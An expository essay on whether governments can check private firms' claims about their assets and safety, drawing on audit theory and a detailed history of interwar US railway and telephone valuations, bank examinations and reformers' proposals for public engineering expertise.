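# Can governments check what private firms say about their assets and their safety?

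## What must a government know to check a firm's claims?

Governments regulate many things that private firms own and build, including railways, electricity networks, aircraft, nuclear plants, medicines, banks and, most recently, frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Much of that work is deciding whether to believe what a firm says. An electricity company tells a commission what its plant is worth, because the commission sets prices that give the company a return on that value, known as the rate base. A manufacturer makes a safety claim when it tells an agency that its product will not cause more than an accepted level of harm. In both cases, the firm has a financial stake in the decision and knows its own property far better than any official does.

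In an audit, someone who did not make the firm's claims checks them against evidence and a standard. A public body needs technical capacity to carry out an audit or to judge whether someone else has done one properly. Technical capacity is the ability to reach its own reasoned judgement on a technical claim, using staff, money, tools and access.

### Why the firm knows more

Economists call it information asymmetry when a firm knows facts about its product or costs that the regulator does not. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) traces it to the ordinary course of business. A manufacturer learns about risks without setting out to, because it tests its product, hears complaints from customers and workers, and owns the production process. Makers of vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, knew of its health risks decades before governments did. An agency can hire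 its own scientists or consult academics, which works well enough for general questions, such as what an air pollutant does to the lungs, but badly for specific ones, such as how far a given plant could cut its emissions and at what cost.

An agency can try to reproduce what the firm knows. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once had its chemists investigate whether cigarette makers were adding nicotine. They tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times, almost around the clock, then spent weeks looking for particles of mica that might have been a source of extra nicotine. They found nothing useful. The agency's head, David Kessler, got much better information from within the industry.

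Forcing a firm to disclose information helps less than one might expect. An agency can do so only if the legislature has given it that power, and the FDA had no general subpoena power in its tobacco rulemaking. A firm can also contest each demand through several stages of review. Officials have to know what to ask for, because a firm under orders tends to answer only the question it was asked. According to the Body of Knowledge on Infrastructure Regulation's *Concluding Observations*, written for utility regulators, financial data show how efficient an operator is willing to appear, but not its innate ability or its effort. A regulator could read all of an operator's accounts and still not know whether the same service might cost a fifth less.

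The firm's advantage has limits. Silence protects an industry only while every firm stays silent, and Coglianese and colleagues point out that a company able to control a risk more cheaply than its rivals may gain by speaking up. Firms also have reasons not to look for hazards, since knowing about one can create pressure for costly changes. If a firm knows the facts and keeps quiet, the regulator's problem is getting those facts, which the firm's engineers could quickly provide. If nobody has looked, or nobody can yet tell, the engineers have no answer to give.

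### Checking is not making

A government can know less than a firm and still check its claims, because a checker does not have to be able to build the thing. An inspector who could never design a boiler can still measure the thickness of its plates and test it under pressure. Nuclear regulators use the term "intelligent customer" for an organisation with a similar skill. *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), defines it as one that can work out what needs doing, specify it, set the standard, supervise the job and evaluate the result before accepting it. ONR had plant operators in mind, and they have leverage that a regulator lacks because they hire the contractor. But the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in its 2018 safety guide on how to organise and staff a nuclear regulator, also applies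 the term to regulators when they buy outside advice. The IAEA guide says that staff who review a plant should have a strong understanding of its design and operation, and experience with the techniques of safety assessment. They therefore need to know much more than a summary would tell them, though not enough to design a reactor.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compares nine auditing regimes, lists four things an auditor needs. Independence is the absence of conflicts of interest, such as those that arise when the firm under audit selects or pays its auditor. Resources are people, money and computing power, along with the flexibility to use them where they are needed. Competence is skill and experience in the kind of audit being done. Access is the extent to which the auditor can get at the evidence, including the firm's data, technology, offices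 and staff.

Hardly anyone who checks a firm's claims has independence, access, resources and competence all at once. In Stein and colleagues' idealised scheme, a public body does well on independence and can obtain access through legal mandates and security clearances, but its resources are inflexible and it builds competence only where the public cares about the risk. A firm's internal auditors know the product and have access throughout the firm, but they serve private interests.

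The four requirements also depend on one another. According to the IAEA guide, the independence of a regulator's decisions "depends greatly on the competence of its staff". An official who cannot follow the firm's argument has to take it on trust, even if he has no tie to the firm and a statute guarantees his independence. Access also depends on competence, because a right to enter the archive is of little use to someone who cannot tell which file matters.

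### Claims that a sample can test

How much competence a checker needs depends heavily on the kind of claim. Suppose a railway company submits an inventory of 100,000 items (wagons, signals, lengths of rail) and 5% of the entries are false: the item does not exist, or is not what the list describes. An official picks 60 entries at random and goes to look. Each pick has a 0.95 chance of being genuine, so the chance that all 60 are genuine is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, and the chance of catching at least one false entry is

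1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 1 − 0.046 ≈ 0.95.

The length of the list barely affects how many visits are needed; sixty would work about as well for an inventory of ten million. The share of false entries matters much more. If it were 1%, the same 60 visits would catch a false entry only about 45% of the time, and the official would need roughly 300 to get back to 95%. The official must be able to recognise a wagon but doesn't need to be an engineer.

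The method works only if the official, not the company, draws the sample. Even then, the official cannot learn from the sample what the company left off the list, and one false entry shows that the inventory contains errors, but not how many. More important, the visits establish that a locomotive exists, but not what it is worth. Its worth depends on wear, obsolescence and prices, and competent engineers can disagree about all of them. An asset appraisal is an estimate of what a firm's property is worth or cost, made for a public purpose such as setting prices. A clerk can therefore verify part of an appraisal, but the rest needs judgement. Even that judgement concerns an object that already exists, so a second appraiser can inspect it.

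A firm may also claim that a new design will not fail in conditions nobody has tested. A government cannot check this claim with a random sample, because every member of the sampled population must have some chance of selection. Here the population would be future combinations of weather, wear, human error and misuse, and nobody has a list of those. If engineers run 60 trials under conditions they thought of, they learn only about those conditions.

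A claim that failures are rare is hard to check even when the conditions are familiar. Suppose a machine fails at a constant rate and its maker claims less than one failure per million hours. Supporting that claim with 95% confidence takes about three million hours of running without a failure. That is about 340 years for one machine, or three and a half years for a hundred running at once, but the regulator usually has to decide about the first machine before a hundred have run for that long.

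The government is left with arguments based on calculations, models, tests of components and comparisons with earlier designs. John Downer, a sociologist who studies how regulators assess technology, doubts that such arguments can prove what they are meant to prove. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2016), he argues that calculations of a new airframe's reliability work in practice, though they cannot work in principle. His later book, *Rational Accidents*, argues more generally that undetectable errors can survive the most rigorous assessment because engineering tests and models have inherent limits. If he is right, one industry's good record is weak evidence that similar paperwork would protect the public in an industry with no record yet.

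Safety claims, like asset claims, can be partly checked by sampling. A firm often presents its safety claim as a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. That evidence includes many documents a checker can sample, such as weld records, test logs and training certificates. Checking 60 of them will expose a careless or dishonest firm much as checking 60 wagons will. But the conclusion can be false even if every document is accurate, because the designers overlooked something. To find the oversight, a checker has to think about the design at least as well as the designers did.

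### Knowledge that does not travel on paper

Some of what good designers know is not written down. *Learning to build the bomb*, a Physics Today article on how states acquire the skills to make nuclear weapons, quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's definition of tacit knowledge. They define it as knowledge "that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", so that people cannot store it or pass it on by wholly impersonal means such as documents and computer files. For example, a test engineer who can see from the shape of a curve that the rig is at fault, and not the part, might be unable to give a rule for doing so.

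This means that a regulator with the right to see every document may still be unable to read them as an insider would. In *Watching the Watchmaker*, Downer (2009) argues from the certification of new aircraft in the United States that regulators of high technology face an inevitable barrier to knowing what they are asked to judge. He says they therefore hand technical questions to people with more tacit knowledge and assess whether those people deserve trust, instead of assessing the machine. The IAEA guide takes nearly the opposite position, that a regulator should not delegate its core responsibilities and, with adequate staff, can reach its own decisions on safety. However, the guide sets out what regulators ought to do and offers no evidence that they manage it, while Downer's paper rests on a single industry, which is weak support for calling the barrier inevitable. The guide also asks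 regulators to capture the tacit knowledge that their own work generates, which will be hard if Spinardi and MacKenzie's "perhaps cannot be" is correct.

### Five degrees of dependence

To judge safety claims, a state therefore needs access to people who know the technology from practice. Here, an industry expert is anyone whose skill comes from designing, building or running what the state regulates, regardless of their current employer. States can depend on these experts in at least five ways, listed roughly from most to least dependent.

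1. The regulator relies on the firm's own data and tests. Officials read what the firm submits and ask for more. Coglianese and colleagues advise against relying on all, "or perhaps even most", of what an industry volunteers, yet they also think that the best information is often available nowhere else.
2. The regulator lets the firm's employees make findings on its behalf. This is delegation. The person who certifies that a part meets the rule draws a salary from the company that made the part, and the regulator oversees the certifier.
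3. The regulator hires consultants who also serve the industry. They work for the state until the contract ends and may look to the industry for the next one. Stein and colleagues remark that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest, for instance because they do consulting work at the same time. The IAEA guide wants outside advisers free of conflicts, but where an industry consists of a handful of firms, an adviser with the right skill and no client among them may not exist.
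4. The regulator employs people who used to work in the industry. They bring their tacit knowledge along, and the firm no longer pays them. Critics call the traffic between regulators and firms, in either direction, the revolving door. The IAEA guide pulls both ways here. It prefers inspectors of major facilities to have worked in similar ones, and it warns against putting recruits from regulated firms into posts that might compromise the regulator's independence.
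5. The state trains its own specialists. New graduates, or scientists from unrelated fields, learn the technology on the public payroll. They need longer training than experienced recruits, and the IAEA guide accepts that a new regulator may at first lean heavily on outside help, so even this route can begin with borrowed teachers.

The claim that a government cannot regulate an industry without "retaining the engineers" could refer to any of five arrangements, partly because "retain" can mean keeping an employee or paying a consultant. Each arrangement has its own hazard. A firm that supplies its own test results can leave some out. A firm's employee who certifies for the regulator has a boss who wants to meet a delivery date, and a consultant may want another contract. A former employee has old colleagues and habits of thought, and may want to return to the firm. An official trained by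 the state may simply miss a flaw. Regulatory capture, in which the regulator serves the industry's interests instead of the public's, could develop under any of these arrangements, but none of them is capture in itself. Whether such ties bias people's judgement is an empirical question, separate from whether the state needs their knowledge.

The arrangements also overlap. An inspector whom the state trained from scratch will still spend much of the week reading the firm's test data.

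### Why competence is hard to keep

Training specialists inside the state looks like the cleanest arrangement, but it is expensive to sustain. Governments commonly set pay by grade and length of service, while firms can pay the market rate for a speciality. The officials with the rarest skills therefore have the most to gain by leaving, and they take any knowledge they haven't written down with them. Stein and colleagues use market salaries to measure how rare an auditor's skill is, and on their scale a nuclear cybersecurity analyst at $122,000 a year counts only as medium. Pay does not decide everything, though. The IAEA guide lists salaries and pensions among the things that attract and keep staff, along with status and authority, professional development and office location. It gives no figures, so it can't be used to judge how large a pay gap those other attractions can offset.

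Fast technical change makes firms' claims harder to check. The economists David Sappington and Joseph Stiglitz, cited by Coglianese and colleagues, noted that regulators learn about firms' technology only after a lag, and that when conditions change rapidly, the information may have little relevance by the time it arrives. Inspectors' skills also go out of date. Suppose an inspector takes three years to train. If design practice turns over every ten years, the state gets about seven years of up-to-date judgement. If it turns over every two, the training is out of date before it ends, unless the inspector spends those years working on current designs, which are mostly inside the firms. Rapid change thus pushes a regulator to rely on people who are still in the industry, just when the industry is competing hardest to employ them.

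## Could the US government value the railways and utilities it regulated between the wars?

Between the wars, American regulators spent much of their time estimating what private companies' property was worth, because the Supreme Court required it. In *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), a case about railway charges that Nebraska had fixed, the Court accepted that a state could limit what a railway charged. But it ruled that a state that set the limit too low was in effect taking the owners' property without due process of law, which the Constitution forbids. The owners were entitled to a fair return on the "fair value" of the property they used to serve the public, so a commission that wanted to cap prices had to find that value first.

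The Court listed things to consider in determining fair value but gave no formula. Justice James McReynolds repeated the list in a 1929 opinion. It included the original cost of construction, later spending on improvements, the market value of the company's bonds and shares, the present cost of construction, probable earnings under the proposed rates, and operating expenses. Each was to have "such weight as may be just and right in each case".

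Two of these items, the market value of a company's securities and its expected earnings, are circular because they depend partly on the commission's own past decisions about rates. Suppose a company earns $6 million a year and investors want a 6% return. Its securities will be worth about $100 million. If the commission cuts the company's rates until it earns $3 million, they will be worth about $50 million.

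Original cost doesn't have this problem, but the courts would not let regulators rely on it alone. They held that if prices had risen since a company built its plant, the owners were entitled to the gain. Companies therefore pressed for reproduction cost, an estimate of what it would cost to rebuild the existing plant at current prices. By 1920 the cost of living was about double its pre-war level, so using reproduction cost instead of original cost could nearly double an older company's rate base.

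### Counting the railways

The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal agency that regulated railways, had wanted a valuation since its first annual report. Thomas Hulme (1916), who represented the railways, explained why in *Federal Valuation of the Railroads in the United States*. A valuation would show whether government rates were confiscatory, whether the companies' balance sheets were accurate, and whether they had issued more securities than their property justified. Congress passed the Valuation Act in March 1913. The bill originally covered only physical property, but a Senate subcommittee widened it to cover everything a railway owned. For each piece of property, the ICC had to report the original cost, the cost of reproduction new, and the cost of reproduction less depreciation.

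In January 1914 the ICC issued an order specifying the maps and profiles that railways had to file, according to Union County, Ohio's *Railroad Valuation Maps*. Most of the sheets measure 25 by 54 inches and cover between half a mile and four miles of track. *ICC Railroad Valuation Records*, the National Archives' guide to the surviving papers, describes the records that followed. Field notes gave the position of every crossing, culvert and bridge to the nearest foot. Other notes covered grading, ballast, ties, track and buildings, including furnishings. Railways submitted schedules of their locomotives and rolling stock, and other schedules covered profits, construction costs and bond issues.

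A form recorded how the railway had acquired each parcel of land. The ICC's appraisers then divided the neighbouring land into zones, starting a new one wherever the value changed, and estimated a price per acre or per square foot. Summary reports on engineering, land and accounts went into a docket for each railway. The ICC announced a tentative valuation and notified the railway, the Attorney General and the governors of the states concerned by registered letter. The Act, as quoted in *Los Angeles & SLR Co. v. United States*, required this notice. Formal proceedings followed before the figure became final.

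Even land, which has a market, was hard to value. The ICC multiplied a railway's acres by a market value per acre. The Kansas City Southern wanted it to find the present cost of acquiring the land instead, and in March 1920 the Supreme Court sided with the railway, as Railway Age (1920) reported. The ICC now had to estimate what a railway would pay to buy its whole right of way again, though no railway was about to do so.

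Accounts of the valuation disagree about who did the work. According to one, the ICC wrote the standards and the railways valued themselves under its nominal supervision, while the National Archives credits the employees of both. The ICC's instructions to its own staff support the National Archives' account. The Online Books Page, a library catalogue, lists a 1914 manual for the ICC's bridge field parties (in *More about United States. Interstate Commerce Commission. Bureau of Valuation*) and instructions for its accountants (1915) and signal staff (1916). In 1919 the Chicago, Rock Island and Pacific published a criticism of the ICC's preliminary engineering report, which would be odd if the railway's own engineers had written the report.

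Still, the ICC relied heavily on the railways for maps, equipment lists and accounts. Each railway had a valuation department or something like one. *Union Pacific ICC Valuation* (2014), an article on a railway history website, adds that companies kept duplicate records to support their side of contested valuations. But the ICC also had its own staff, who could walk the line and check whether a bridge was there.

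Time (1925) reported that the large railways had spent $80.4 million on the valuation by the end of 1924. The ICC had spent $25.6 million by the middle of that year and expected to spend another half a million by its end. The railways had therefore spent about three times as much as the government. *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Company* (1943) includes testimony by the general counsel of the railway executives' association that the railways and the government together had spent about $178 million by 1931.

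That last document, a main source for this period, is a supplement to a government brief. The Federal Power Commission and its allies compiled it to persuade the Supreme Court to drop fair value, and they chose quotations that in their view "thoroughly discredit" it. The $178 million figure comes from the railways' lawyer, who also had reason to stress the burden. But the figure is plausible, since it equals about 0.8% of the ICC's valuation of the large railways at the end of 1930, and a former counsel to the Illinois commission put the usual cost of an appraisal at 0.5% to 1% of the property's reproduction cost.

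### What the railway valuations were good for

In 1920 Congress told the ICC to use the valuations to set rates that would give the railways as a whole a fair return on the value of their property. Any railway that earned more than 6% on its own value had to put half the excess in a reserve fund and pay the other half to the ICC, so a higher valuation reduced what it owed.

The St. Louis & O'Fallon, a coal line in Illinois with nine miles of main track, became the test case. The ICC valued it at $856,065 for 1920. It used current prices for land and roughly the original cost for recent additions, but for structures and equipment older than mid-1914, it added nothing for the rise in construction costs since then. The railway sued, and in 1929 the Supreme Court annulled the ICC's order. McReynolds held that Congress had told the ICC to follow the law on valuation, which required it to consider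 present costs. He said the question of how much weight those costs deserved was not before the Court.

Justice Louis Brandeis dissented and explained why the ICC had balked. Hardly anyone was building new railways, so the ICC could estimate present costs only by applying a price index to old ones, "as the basis for a guess". The result would be the cost of an identical railway, which no sensible engineer would build. The O'Fallon's five locomotives were almost 21 years old on average, and one was built in 1874. To correct for outdated equipment, the ICC would have to compare each line with a modern one designed for the same traffic, and repeat the exercise every year for every railway in the country, which Brandeis called "a stupendous task". For the railways as a whole, the index method gave a reproduction cost of more than $40 billion in 1920, more than twice the investment of about $19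 billion shown in the companies' books.

Justice Harlan Stone, who also dissented, suspected that nobody would have thought of questioning the order if the ICC had not gone out of its way to attack reproduction cost in its report. He may have been right, but if the ICC could keep its valuation only by staying quiet about its reasoning, it was in a poor position to defend that valuation.

The valuations mattered less to freight rates than Congress had expected. In 1920 the ICC put the railways' total value at $18.9 billion and raised freight rates by between 25% and 40%, depending on the region, to yield 6% on it. On many basic goods the new rates were more than shippers would pay, and within a year the railways were applying to cut them. According to Brandeis, they earned the full prescribed return in only one year between 1920 and 1927. Ships, lorries and pipelines were taking their business.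 By 1932, in the Depression, the large railways' net operating income had fallen to $326 million (Interstate Commerce Commission 1933). That was about 1.5% of the ICC's valuation at the end of 1930, so a 6% cap had little effect.

The valuations did have some uses. The government withheld nearly $700,000 in mail payments from one Virginia railway to cover excess earnings that the ICC claimed. Time reported that the ICC updated its valuations for hearings on a 15% freight increase and valued the large railways at $21.7 billion at the end of 1930, against a book value of $23.5 billion. This helps with Hulme's question about excess securities, because the railways' debt and shares came to $18.9 billion, less than the ICC's valuation. As a group, they therefore do not look over-capitalised, but the valuations were still tentative and the totals don't show whether any single company was. *Union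 Pacific ICC Valuation* reports that the historians Ari and Olive Hoogenboom judged the whole exercise inconclusive on whether rates were too high. They also found that the ICC's Bureau of Valuation came to spend more than the rest of the agency.

### The New York telephone system

Fair value mattered more for local utilities than for railways, because utility customers had no alternative like the ships and lorries that competed with the railways. At a 6% return, every extra $10 million in a telephone company's rate base could add $600,000 a year to its customers' bills.

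The New York Telephone Company sued over rates that the state's Public Service Commission had set in 1923 and 1926, claiming that they confiscated its property. A federal court appointed a master, an official who hears evidence and reports to the judges. The property ended up with at least six valuations, which the 1943 brief reprints from a dissent by Stone. The last column shows what the company could earn under each valuation at an illustrative 6% return.

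| Source of the valuation | Value ($ million) | 6% return ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the commission | 366.9 | 22.0 |
| Federal court | 397.2 | 23.8 |
| Minority of the commission | 405.5 | 24.3 |
| Court's master | 518.1 | 31.1 |
| Company, from the Whittemore appraisal | 528.8 | 31.7 |
| Company, from the Stone & Webster appraisal | 615.0 | 36.9 |

One might guess that the two sides had counted different things. They had not. The court's opinion, by Judge Martin Manton (1929), in *New York Telephone Co. v. Prendergast*, says that there was no real dispute about any quantity and little about most of the prices. The arguments were over what to include:

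- The "inexperience factor". The company bought a type of automatic switching equipment from Western Electric, which had the same parent, American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T), and was the only firm that made it. The master asked what an outside manufacturer with no experience would have had to spend, and added $17.4 million. The court took this out, because a company rebuilding its system would simply buy from Western Electric again.
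- Going value, the extra worth of a business that is already running. The master allowed $35 million and the court $10 million. Much of the company's claim was for training staff and keeping records, which it had already charged to operating expenses.
- Financing. The master allowed $22.9 million for the cost of raising capital, although AT&T had supplied all of it. The court struck this out, along with $4.8 million for bankers' engineers and interest on preliminary costs.
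- Depreciation. Experts who had examined most of the plant put it at $53.6 million. But the company had built up a depreciation reserve of $125 million out of its revenue. The court held it to the larger figure, which cut the valuation by another $71.4 million.

These corrections come to about $141 million. The master had valued the whole system at $604.2 million, and 85.75% of its use was for calls within the state, which were the only ones the commission regulated. That gives

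(604.2 − 141.4) × 0.8575 ≈ 397,

which is the court's figure to within about 0.1%. So the entire gap between the master and the judges, $121 million, came from a handful of questions about what counts as a cost. Only depreciation was something an engineer could go and look at, and the court settled that from the company's own accounts.

The company had a better case than its headline appraisal figures suggest. Leaving out a temporary surcharge, its net income from the regulated business in 1926 was $19.9 million. That was a return of 5.4% even on the commission majority's valuation, and the commission had meant to allow up to 7%. Manton concluded that the rates were confiscatory on any valuation the figures could reasonably support. He also accepted that the books understated what the plant had cost, because for years the company had left out items such as interest during construction. He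 thought that competent and honest witnesses gave a court the best evidence the subject allowed, even though their estimates were uncertain.

That evidence took more than ten years to gather and filled 37,000 pages of testimony. A former chairman of the state commission estimated that the company's appraisal cost about $5 million. By coincidence, the court's valuation was within 0.2% of $397.9 million, the cost shown in the company's books less the depreciation that the experts had observed. That figure could be calculated without estimating the cost of rebuilding the New York telephone system.

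### Two estimates in Indiana

The 1943 brief also quotes a law review article about a case in which two of Indiana's own engineers differed by $4 million over the value of the same telephone company. In his opinion in that case, *Indiana Bell Telephone Co. v. Public Service Commission*, Circuit Judge Page (1924) listed an estimate of about $24 million from the staff of the commission's chief engineer, Earl Carter, and one of about $28 million from Bemis, an expert witness whom Page did not count among the engineering staff.

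Carter had valued the whole plant at average prices for 1913 to 1917. Bemis thought this was right only for property installed before 1917, and valued everything newer at current prices. He also added construction in progress, supplies and cash. None of these differences concerned the condition of the plant, which Bemis had never seen.

The company's own figures for the same plant varied even more. It valued its physical property at $42.1 million on current prices, at $35.8 million on average prices for 1916 to 1920, and at about $2 million less than that on a ten-year average. The highest figure is about $8 million above the lowest, twice the gap between Carter's and Bemis's figures.

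Indiana's commission was also short of technical capacity. Carter was a professional who gave a paper on utility valuation in March 1924 at a conference of commission engineers, which the director of the federal Bureau of Standards opened. But his price index for telephone plant combined 30 parts metal with 11 parts Indianapolis union wages and one part building materials, while the company's index was based on what it had actually paid for telephone construction. In mid-1922, Carter's index stood at 137 and the company's at 194. A plant that cost $10 million when both stood at 100 would cost $13.7 million to reproduce on Carter's index and $19.4 million on the company's.

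No witness for the commission analysed the company's figures, although they had access to its records of what it had paid, and Page was "much impressed" by this omission. The commission could have avoided this failure by having an engineer who knew telephone construction compare the company's curve with a sample of its invoices. If the invoices had supported the curve, the commission would have had a better index. If they hadn't, the company would have had a much weaker case. But checking the invoices could not have settled which years' prices the commission should use.

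Page believed it was "fundamentally unsound" to count any increase in the value of property after a utility had put it to use, and he saw this as a bigger problem than the experts. He followed the precedents anyway and chose the five-year average.

### Biased experts or a bad question?

Experts on the same side often disagreed widely, so a desire to please clients cannot fully explain the range of valuations. New York Telephone's two appraisals were $86 million apart. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers admitted in 1917 that its profession had no uniform idea of reproduction cost. Some engineers assumed the conditions under which the company had originally built the plant, others assumed present conditions, and some mixed the two. The economist I. L. Sharfman, writing about the ICC's railway figures, blamed the method rather than a lack of skill in applying it. The brief's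 compilers picked these quotations to suit their case, but an engineering society had little reason to criticize its own members' work.

But loyalty to the client also played a part. In both New York and Indiana, every company valuation was higher than every figure from the commission's side. If the experts had only been struggling with a vague question, some of their errors should have gone the other way. The Indianapolis Water Company is a more telling example. While its rates were under review, the company and the state commission took seven months to agree on a value for the whole property so that the company could issue bonds. That value supported the commission's later valuation for setting rates, but the company fought the later valuation up to the Supreme Court. The case produced more than forty estimates, from $8.6 million to $25.4 million. The property was the same throughout, but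 the company's incentive to seek a high value had changed.

An expert with a stake in the answer can exploit a vague question. In a Los Angeles telephone case, Carl Wheat, a lawyer with long experience of rate cases, found that the company had included $3.2 million for cutting and replacing pavement that nobody had cut, and $1.6 million for disconnected telephones still in former customers' homes. It had also used a recent price increase by its affiliate, Western Electric, to claim about $7 million more than a five-year average would have given. Cross-examination exposed the pavement and telephone claims, which suggests that a determined official could catch the cruder inflation without knowing how to design a telephone exchange.

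The supply of experts made the problem worse. The Indianapolis Times' *Two Engineers Witnesses for Bell Company* reported that the head of a Chicago consulting firm and one of his associates testified for Indiana Bell when it returned with a claim of $45 million. The Federal Trade Commission warned in 1935 that lawyers, engineers and accountants with utility connections would use their influence to preserve a system that paid them so well. Customers usually paid for rate cases, because companies could count the cost as an operating expense.

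Wisconsin came close to testing whether more public engineers would have helped. Its commission put about 100 years of staff time into appraising the Wisconsin Telephone Company, and its accountants spent another 25. The company had about 200 men working on its own appraisal for two years. *Wisconsin Telephone Co. v. Public Service Commission* records that the trial judge's rate base still differed from the commission's by $16 million, for exchange plant with a book value of $57 million. For depreciation alone, the court deducted $5.3 million and the commission almost $13 million. Even a well-staffed commission could not produce a figure that a court would accept in this case, though one case can't prove that a large staff was useless.

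Some commissions tried to avoid a fresh appraisal. Maryland's took a court's 1923 valuation of the Chesapeake & Potomac Telephone Company, added the net cost of later plant, and used price indexes to convert the total into 1932 dollars. *West v. Chesapeake Potomac Telephone Co of Baltimore City* describes the method, which needs good accounts and a reliable index but hardly any engineers. In 1935 the US Supreme Court rejected it as erroneous from start to finish. Because the courts struck down cheaper substitutes, commissions still had to use a value that their experts could not determine precisely.

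### The bank examinations of 1933

Officials could judge private assets much faster when the question was simpler. In June 1933, after thousands of banks had failed, Congress created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to insure deposits from 1 January 1934. State-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System could join only after the FDIC had examined them, and it had about three months to examine nearly 8,000. When the insurance began, it covered more than 13,000 banks, including those in the Federal Reserve System.

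Examiners had to decide whether a bank was solvent, meaning that its assets covered what it owed. A bank that owed $1 million was solvent whether its loans and bonds were worth $1.2 million or $1.6 million. A telephone commission had no such margin for error, because every dollar of value went into the rate base used to set customers' bills. Federal and state governments had also employed bank examiners for decades, so the FDIC could draw on an established public profession, while the ICC had to write its field manuals as it went along.

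The examiners worked quickly, but that does not show they were right. When they judged a bank that was close to insolvency, they faced much the same difficulty as the telephone appraisers. In 1933 a mortgage on an idle factory had no reliable market price, and its eventual worth depended on when the economy would recover, which nobody could predict.

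## What remedies did interwar reformers propose?

*Value of Regulation in PUF 89 Years Ago*, an article in the utilities' trade journal Public Utilities Fortnightly, reports that in 1930 its editor, Henry Spurr, thought the commissions had functioned "remarkably well". Reformers disagreed with him, and with each other about what had gone wrong. Herbert Hoover, a mining engineer and Commerce Secretary for most of the 1920s, wanted engineers from the companies and the commissions to work together. Morris Cooke, also an engineer, thought that the best engineers already worked for the companies and that the public needed its own. Justice Brandeis wanted commissions to look up what a plant had cost instead of estimating what it was worth. Supporters of public power wanted the government to run some plants itself and find out what electricity cost to supply.

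### Cooperation with the industry

Hoover's department included the Bureau of Standards, a laboratory that maintained units of measurement and did research in physics and engineering. In March 1923 the bureau held a conference for engineers employed by state utility commissions. The bureau's *Technical Conference of State Utility Commission Engineers* (1924) lists 23 of these engineers, from 15 states and the District of Columbia.

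Hoover said that his department had almost no regulatory authority and was not seeking more. He thought the two sides could solve many of the problems of regulation together, and he trusted engineers to do it because they put numbers on economic questions. He complained that economists judged an argument by its length. New York Telephone's two rival appraisals soon showed that he was too optimistic about engineers.

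He also said that "utility engineers" had suggested the conference. He may have meant the commissions' own engineers rather than the companies', since he had just told his audience that they were partly responsible for the conference themselves. The Bureau's director, George Burgess, credited an informal meeting in December 1922 with representatives of seven state commissions, who had come to Washington to revise an electrical safety code.

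The Bureau had a record of useful work with companies. It wrote voluntary codes based on its own experiments, what utilities did in the field, and the judgement of experienced engineers. With the help of manufacturers and utilities, it had buried samples in 46 typical soils around the country to find out how soil corrodes pipes and cables. Its telephone staff had surveyed the government's own service in Washington and saved $60,000 a year without making the service worse. The telephone company cooperated, although the saving presumably came out of its revenue, and the Bureau's staff learned a good deal about telephone equipment.

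Manfred Toeppen, Michigan's engineer, noticed that the programme included nothing about rates, which he considered one of the most urgent questions before the commissions. He asked whether the Bureau could study the technical side of rates. E. C. Crittenden, the head of its electrical division, replied that the Bureau had deliberately stayed out of rates because the public was divided on whether it should do such work. He said it might change its policy, but only at the request and with the approval of "the interests whose cooperation we would need".

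Those interests included the companies, so a utility could keep the Bureau from looking into its rates by withholding approval. The Bureau had reason to be cautious because it could not enforce its codes and relied on companies for access to their lines and data. If it had taken sides on rates, it might have lost the cooperation that made its other work possible. But cooperation worked best where both sides stood to gain, as with corroded pipes, and less well in disputes over money, such as the rate base.

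The commissions' engineers did discuss valuation the following year. According to the Bureau of Standards' *Second Technical Conference of State Utility Commission Engineers* (1925), their own committee devoted the whole first day to it, while Burgess repeated that the subject lay outside the Bureau's work. Earl Carter, whose price index had fared badly in the Indiana Bell case, said his commission added a flat 15% to the cost of physical plant for engineering, supervision, interest during construction, small omissions and similar items. On $20 million of plant, this would add $3 million. The Bureau's buried samples could help an appraiser estimate how long a cable would last, but no experiment could show that 15% was the right allowance.

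### Engineers who worked for the public

Cooke had come across a different problem before the First World War when, as Philadelphia's director of public works, he challenged the Philadelphia Electric Company's rates. In *Snapping Cords* (1915), he complained that leading engineers, including professors, were in the utilities' pay. A city would struggle to find an expert of the same standing who had no utility as a client.

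There is some support for his complaint. Stone & Webster, whose appraisal of the New York telephone system was the highest of all, had a national portfolio of streetcar and electric companies, so it had an interest in high valuations beyond its fee from any one client. *Courteous Capitalism* (Robert, 2016) describes how its executives brought in a public relations expert in 1921 to advise them on fending off strict regulation and public ownership. Of the four papers on valuation in the American Academy of Political and Social Science's *State Regulation of Public Utilities* (1914), one is by an assistant to the president of a utility holding company, one by a consulting engineer and one by a former commissioner. Only the fourth author worked for a commission at the time, as its librarian and statistician. This suggests that few valuation experts worked for the public, though it doesn't prove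 that the experts' figures were wrong.

Cooke wanted the public to employ its own engineers. Most cities could not afford a specialist in every kind of utility, so he helped found the Utilities Bureau to let them share expert advice. In the 1920s he directed Pennsylvania's Giant Power Survey, a public study of how the state might generate and distribute electricity.

The commissions had few engineers to match against the companies'. Attendance at the 1923 conference gives a rough idea of the numbers. Maryland, which is next to Washington, sent seven engineers, but thirteen of the other fourteen states sent only one each. Some surely left colleagues at home, so this isn't a count of staff. In the largest cases, the companies also had far more money to spend. If an engineer cost $5,000 a year, the $5 million that New York Telephone reportedly spent on its appraisal would have paid for 1,000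 engineers for a year. Commissions also lost people to the industry. A. B. Campbell represented Iowa at the 1923 conference, but in 1924 somebody else did, and an A. B. Campbell, presumably the same man, represented the National Electric Light Association, the electricity companies' trade body.

Staffing was partly a political problem. I. L. Sharfman, who wrote the Academy's survey of state laws, counted 48 commissions in 1914. Voters elected 20 of them and governors appointed 27, usually with the state senate's consent. Sharfman thought appointment would probably attract abler people, but he doubted that legislation alone could solve the problem, because the solution depended on whether the public would trust trained experts in government.

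In *The Public and Its Government* (1930), Felix Frankfurter, a Harvard law professor who later joined the Supreme Court, argued for a permanent, disinterested civil service on the British model, with enough standing to attract able people for a whole career. He endorsed the maxim that experts should be on tap but not on top. Elected officials would still choose the goals of policy, but they would no longer have to get their facts from the companies.

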